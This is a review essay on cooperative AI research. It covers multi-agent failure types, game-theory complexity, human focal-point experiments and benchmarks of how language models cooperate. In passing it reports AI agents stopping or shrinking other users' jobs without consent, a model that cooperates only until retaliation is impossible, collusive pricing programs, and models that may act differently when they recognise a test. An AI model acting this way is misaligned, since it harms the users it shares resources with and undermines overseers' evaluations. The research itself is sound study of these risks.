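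*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) bases its classification of failures on the distinction. In "miscoordination", agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In "conflict", they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. The third category, "collusion", is cooperation where people want competition, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

In one experiment on miscoordination, simulated cars had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. The researchers trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same aim, but training them on different rules made them worse at coordinating.

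Hammond and colleagues expect general progress in AI to deal with most miscoordination. If agents want the same outcome and can talk, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. If Holmes and Moriarty both wanted to meet, for example, a single telegram would be enough. Miscoordination remains a problem where talking is too slow, too expensive or a threat to privacy.

Conflict may get worse as AI agents become more capable, because they also get better at pursuing their owners' interests at others' expense. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later, which few people would bother to do themselves. Hammond and colleagues recognise that AI could also reduce conflict by finding compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. They worry that advanced systems might overcome human cooperation problems but then have more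 complicated ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

This argument bears more directly on difficulty than the other three, but their definition of conflict is too broad for the prediction to apply to all of it. They count any mixed-motive outcome as conflict if a Pareto improvement was possible. That includes a war, but also two friends with different favourite cafés who fail to meet because neither can phone. Better communication would help the friends almost as much as a team. The prediction is more plausible where agents communicate well and one still gains by misleading or exploiting the other.

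### Where alignment fits

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system want what its user or developer intends. Dafoe and colleagues describe it as a "vertical" coordination problem between a human principal, the party on whose behalf the system acts, and a machine agent. If alignment succeeds completely, the two have purely common interests, so they are at the edge of the scheme. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" coordination among several principals, whose preferences all count. Researchers in cooperative AI take those preferences as given, while alignment researchers try to shape the machine's preferences.

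Aligning each agent with its owner (the vertical problem) does not solve the problem of getting agents to cooperate with each other (the horizontal problem). Suppose two people are in a game of Chicken and each sends a perfectly aligned agent to play it. Each agent adopts its owner's payoffs, so the agents face the same matrix as their owners, with the same temptation to go straight. Alignment could even make the agents less restrained, if they would otherwise have cared a little about everybody.

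The vertical problem, however, becomes a common-payoff game only once alignment succeeds. Until then, the machine's goals may differ from the human's, and the relationship has mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues note that researchers in this situation turn to methods of control, which keep the human's preferences dominant whatever the machine's goals are. Cooperation is difficult even when interests are shared, because people cannot fully state their preferences and the machine still has to learn them. Vertical and horizontal problems therefore differ more in whose preferences should count than in how far the parties' interests agree.

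### From a distinction to a funding rule

The distinction affects researchers' chances of getting funding. In 2025 the foundation, whose grants had by then ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, told applicants that it was significantly less likely to rate fully cooperative work highly on impact, and that it would generally not consider work on aligning one agent with one principal. It is stricter in one grant area, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, where it does not expect to fund any work in which agents share rewards, or any method that works only if somebody controls the design of every agent. The foundation repeats the 2025 rules in its call for the *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, open until 20 December 2026, but it plans to refresh its research priorities in 2027.

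A larger programme uses a different dividing line, based mainly on whether the agents belong to different principals. In June 2026, the foundation announced in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) that the four organisations were offering up to $10 million for research on large populations of interacting agents. Applicants must also show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. The organisers' list of *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes single-agent safety and any solution that depends on one overseer governing all the agents. It also excludes simple repeated matrix games, unless researchers can credibly extend the results to language-model agents that use tools and remember past events.

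Agents with different principals often have different objectives, but either difference can occur without the other. The cars with American and Indian rules could come from two manufacturers and still share a goal, and a single company might create rivalry among its own agents by rewarding each separately. The 2025 rules favour problems in which objectives differ, whoever owns the agents. Under the 2026 condition, a failure between two companies' agents can qualify even if the agents share an objective.

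Other research agendas also focus on diverging interests. Jesse Clifton's 2020 agenda concerns cooperation and conflict in a world with transformative AI. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 agenda by Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, among other work, for the idea that AI systems may be able to make new kinds of commitments by being transparent to one another. Such commitments matter most when an agent would otherwise be tempted to break a promise. The Concordia contest, which Chandler Smith and colleagues reported on in 2025, tested how language-model agents handled text-based mixed-motive situations with unfamiliar partners, from haggling to collective action.

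Pant and Yu's Coopetition-Gym lets researchers vary the mix of interests within an experiment. It contains twenty simulated environments, four of them modelled on real relationships such as the alliance between Renault and Nissan. The software keeps the payoffs of each environment separate from the rewards that train the agents. In "private" mode each agent learns from its own payoff, in "cooperative" mode all learn from a common objective, and "integrated" mode lies between the two, with weights for how much each agent depends on the others. Changing the mode has much the same effect as changing λ, because it changes the agents' concern for each other but not the situation.

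Pant and Yu trained sixteen learning algorithms in every environment and every mode, seven times each, so that researchers can check whether an algorithm that does well in a team also does well among rivals. However, the agents' choices are very simple, since at each step an agent picks one number that sets how much it cooperates.

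## Is cooperation in fact harder in mixed-motive games?

If cooperation is hard because interests clash, it should be easier for players with a common payoff. In theory, whether it is easier depends on whether those players can all see the same things.

### Computing a plan

Among two-player matrix games, those with common interests are the easiest to solve. A computer only has to find the cell with the largest payoff and assign each player the matching row or column. Zero-sum games, which are pure conflict, take more work, but linear programming, a standard way to find the best value under linear constraints, solves them in a time that grows moderately with the size of the matrix. Mixed-motive games are harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other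 problems that have no known fast method.

Common-payoff games become far harder when the partners observe different things. For example, two robots searching a building for survivors might share one score but be unable to talk. Each needs a rule, written in advance, for everything it might see. If a robot has two possible actions at each step and makes one of two observations afterwards, it could face 31 histories over five steps (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). That allows 2³¹ rules, or about two billion, for each robot, so the planner has to find the best pair among more than four billion billion. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that problems of this kind are NEXP-complete, so no method can solve all of them in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

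Comparing that result with linear programming is a little unfair, because a matrix already lists every complete rule. It is fairer to write both games as trees of moves and observations. In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo found a fast method for two-player zero-sum trees in which the players forget nothing. For partners with common payoffs, Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern proved in 2001 that finding the best joint plan is NP-hard even if each partner moves only once. A player in a zero-sum game can prepare for the worst reply, but each partner's best rule depends on the other's.

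Mixed motives don't remove this difficulty, since a hard team problem stays hard when the robots' goals differ slightly. Free communication would help, because a single planner could then decide for both robots. These results all concern the worst case, and everyday tasks can be much easier.

### People and focal points

People often coordinate without computing anything, by choosing an option that stands out to all of them, which Schelling called a focal point. In one of his informal experiments, people tried to name the same side of a coin as an unseen partner, and 36 of 42 said heads. He then gave the partners, A and B, different stakes. If both said heads, A would get $3 and B $2, and if both said tails, A would get $2 and B $3. Most people still said heads, including 16 of the 22 in A's role and 15 of the 22 in B's. Randomly paired partners would match 58% of the time, compared with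 76% in the version without conflict.

Game theorists call the second version Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Holmes and Moriarty's third railway journey has the same structure.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that much smaller payoff differences can harm coordination more. In one design, players chose between options labelled X and Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, enough for random pairs to match 64% of the time. When one player instead received $5.10 for matching on X and the other $5.10 for matching on Y, the match rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. Raising the larger payment to $6 gave a match rate of 46%, and raising it to $10 gave 47%. According to Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal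 Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, when the difference was ten cents, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did. When the difference was larger, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

The result depends partly on how the experimenters presented the choice. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) replaced the list of payments with a picture of a table. Each player had a base on one side, and two discs with cash values lay between the bases. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some rounds one disc lay nearer to each base, which suggested an obvious split. In other rounds the layout suggested no obvious split. The figures below are the players' expected earnings as a share of the money available.

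| Values of the two discs | Layout suggests a split | Neutral layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (no conflict) | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Focal points therefore still help people coordinate when the conflict is mild and they see themselves as dividing things up, but the benefit shrinks from 37 percentage points to 2 as the conflict grows.

Unequal payoffs might cause this decline even without a conflict, because people may resent earning less than a partner. The "pizza night" game in the 2020 review tests this. A couple choose between two pizzerias, and one partner will enjoy the meal more wherever they go. The payoffs are unequal, but both players rank the outcomes identically. Pairs agreed less often than in games with equal payoffs but more often than in Battle of the Sexes, even when one player stood to get 17 and the other 4. Conflict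 of interest was therefore the main cause of failure. This is the cleanest evidence that mixed motives make cooperation harder for people who cannot talk.

A single message can remove most of the difficulty. In a 1993 experiment, Russell Cooper and colleagues had pairs play Battle of the Sexes, where coordinating earned one player 600 points and the other 200. The pairs reached the row player's preferred outcome 19% of the time without communication and 96% of the time when the row player could send one non-binding message.

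### Language models in six games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 15 language models in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They took descriptions of AI risks from a public database and had a model turn them into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of one of six games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. In each story, two copies of the same model chose without communicating, and they succeeded if their choices produced the highest total payoff.

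| Game | Stories | Average success | Range across models | Success by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Conflict | 28 | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.25 |
| Coordination | 180 | 0.80 | 0.50–0.92 | 0.50 |
| Chicken | 379 | 0.77 | 0.36–0.92 | 0.25–0.75 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 0.57 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.25 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 0.47 | 0.23–0.68 | 0.50 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 0.47 | 0.02–0.98 | 0.25 |

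Average success seems to fall as interests diverge, but the averages are hard to compare because random play succeeds more often in some games than in others (last column). Two players tossing coins match half the time in Coordination and Battle of the Sexes, where either match counts, but both cooperate only a quarter of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma. So although the models scored 0.47 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, they did better than chance in the first and slightly worse in the second. Chicken is hard to place because in many of its stories one driver swerving gives the same total payoff as both swerving, so three of the four outcomes count as successes.

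The high score in Coordination also comes partly from a habit of picking the first option. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in a version that stated the payoffs, success fell by 10.5 points from 85%. The No Conflict stories were only a sanity check.

The Prisoner's Dilemma average combines models that almost always cooperated, such as Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.98, with models that almost never did, such as Grok 4.1 Fast at 0.02. They all played the same game, so the conflict of interest alone cannot explain the failures.

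### What the instructions change

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found much less cooperation. They gave six models four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. All the recent models defected nearly every time, but the older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its choices in most of the games.

Both studies tested some of the same models, so a difference in models cannot explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories but almost always defected in *CoopEval*. The framing is a more likely cause. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time. The instruction to maximise points also encourages defection, and a model that defects under it is following its instructions correctly. The low scores in *CoopEval* therefore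 show how models play when they pursue only their own payoff, while the higher scores in the stories also reflect how much they care about everyone else.

Beliefs about the other player also affect cooperation. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also told models to maximise their own reward, but added that the other player was a copy of the same model. GPT-5.6 Luna then got roughly halfway from the equilibrium to the best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who expects a copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives it a higher reward than mutual defection.

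Tewolde and colleagues then added institutions to their dilemmas. Without any institution, the models scored 0.07 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Contracts, which let players promise each other payments that depend on what they do, raised the score to 0.80. Mediation raised it to 0.70 by letting players delegate their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knew in advance, such as cooperating only if all players had delegated. The models proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them. Repeating the game with the same partner gave 0.59, while showing each player a new partner's record gave at most 0.32.

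These differences are surprising because Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediation, repetition and a full enough record can all sustain cooperation among selfish players in equilibrium. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the models still have to settle on the cooperative one. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned more, cooperation under contracts, mediation and repetition rose to almost 1.

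Institutions can also make outcomes worse. Cobben and colleagues added descriptions of messages and contracts to their Chicken stories. Models that predicted the other side would swerve often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

### Does conflict get worse with capability?

Hammond and colleagues predicted that general progress in AI would eliminate most miscoordination but could make conflict worse. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's capability and the welfare it achieved. In *CoopEval*, the oldest model was the most cooperative without institutions, as the prediction suggests, but it did worst under mediation, scoring 0.24 while three newer models scored above 0.85. Stronger models seem better at identifying when defection raises their payoff and when it no longer does.

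A larger comparison suggests that a model's developer matters more for cooperation than its capability. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Success at coordination was between 0.62 and 0.85 for all 25 models.

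But a higher cooperation rate does not always mean a more trustworthy partner. In games with a known last round, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini's pattern is closer to what Hammond and colleagues feared, because cooperating until nobody can retaliate takes some skill.

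### Failures among agents that share a goal

Common goals do not guarantee success either. The simulated drivers in Hammond and colleagues' experiment failed because they had learned different rules, but agents can also fail because they are too alike. The hardest of the seven two-player games in Sinishaw and colleagues' study was an anti-coordination game, in which both players gain by choosing different actions. Several smaller open-weight models scored close to the worst possible result, although they did well when they had to choose the same action. Two copies that reason in the same way tend to make the same choice, and if they each toss a coin, they still match half the time. The game's description fits a common-payoff game, but it would also fit a game in which each player prefers a different split, so the result is only suggestive evidence about common goals. The two frontier models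 in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, beat the equilibrium in nearly every game.

The same problem appears in larger groups. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents with identical prompts each sent a job to one of two services, A with room for six jobs and B with room for two. If all nine choose A because they learn it is working well, they complete six jobs and leave B idle. If each chose A with probability 0.81, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average, and a planner assigning the jobs could complete eight. The agents' interests conflict slightly over who gets a place, but most of the loss comes from everyone drawing the same conclusion from the same evidence.

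*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task, in which either one agent or a team of nine, all running the same model, had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible on the data provided. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

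The team members kept to their own parts of the job. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. What worked best was putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements. This is evidence that members of a team can neglect a goal they share, but it is not purely a failure of cooperation, because the teams' programs also cost less to run. The teams balanced safety and cost differently from the single agent, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance as the right one.

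### One agent each or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. They compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, the users were researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while the team achieved 30% if its members could talk and 7% if they could not. Teams also did worse in the other settings, although the gap varied a great deal.

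Some of the behaviour looks like conflict. In the budget setting, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the interference probably doesn't explain the teams' poor results.

Many of the other failures could happen in any team, and two remedies reduced some of them without changing what the users wanted. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, a smaller share of the agents did anything at all. When agents arranged a group meal or trip, one of them often placed the order before reading a message about what another user needed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without this change rescued 46%. In a clinic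 where agents competed for urgent appointments, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

The comparison changes both the number of agents and whose interests each agent serves, so it cannot isolate the effect of conflicting interests. Isolating it would require a team of separate agents with a common goal, working on the same tasks. One variation comes close to this by telling agents who share a queue for software changes the release manager's order of priority. With that information, the Opus 5 team achieved about 97% of the best value, up from 81%. But the priority order gave the agents new information as well as a common aim.

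### Can toy games predict real behaviour?

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that such experiments reveal much about future agents. She argues that simple games leave out too much, while in complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Irrelevant details of wording affect models' choices, and the famous games were probably in their training data. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate by accident, which could give false reassurance. She would rather measure specific properties, such as whether an agent keeps its commitments or can be exploited, and work out how each affects the outcomes of interactions.

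The gap between *GT-HARMBENCH* and *CoopEval* supports her point about wording. If a model cooperates in 75% of stories but almost never when playing for points, no single cooperation rate could predict its behaviour at work. Her worry about accidental cooperation applies less to recent models, which in *CoopEval* mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and the likely equilibrium. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models and found signs that they recognised the test in only 0.34% of samples, though a model can recognise a test without writing that it does.

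Toy games are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting how often agents will cooperate. Models did better in Coordination than in the Prisoner's Dilemma whether they read a story or saw the payoffs, though the size of the gap changed. Tilli herself accepts simulations as a way to test hypotheses about the effects of particular properties. The effect of conflicting interests can be tested this way, by changing the agents' goals and keeping everything else the same.
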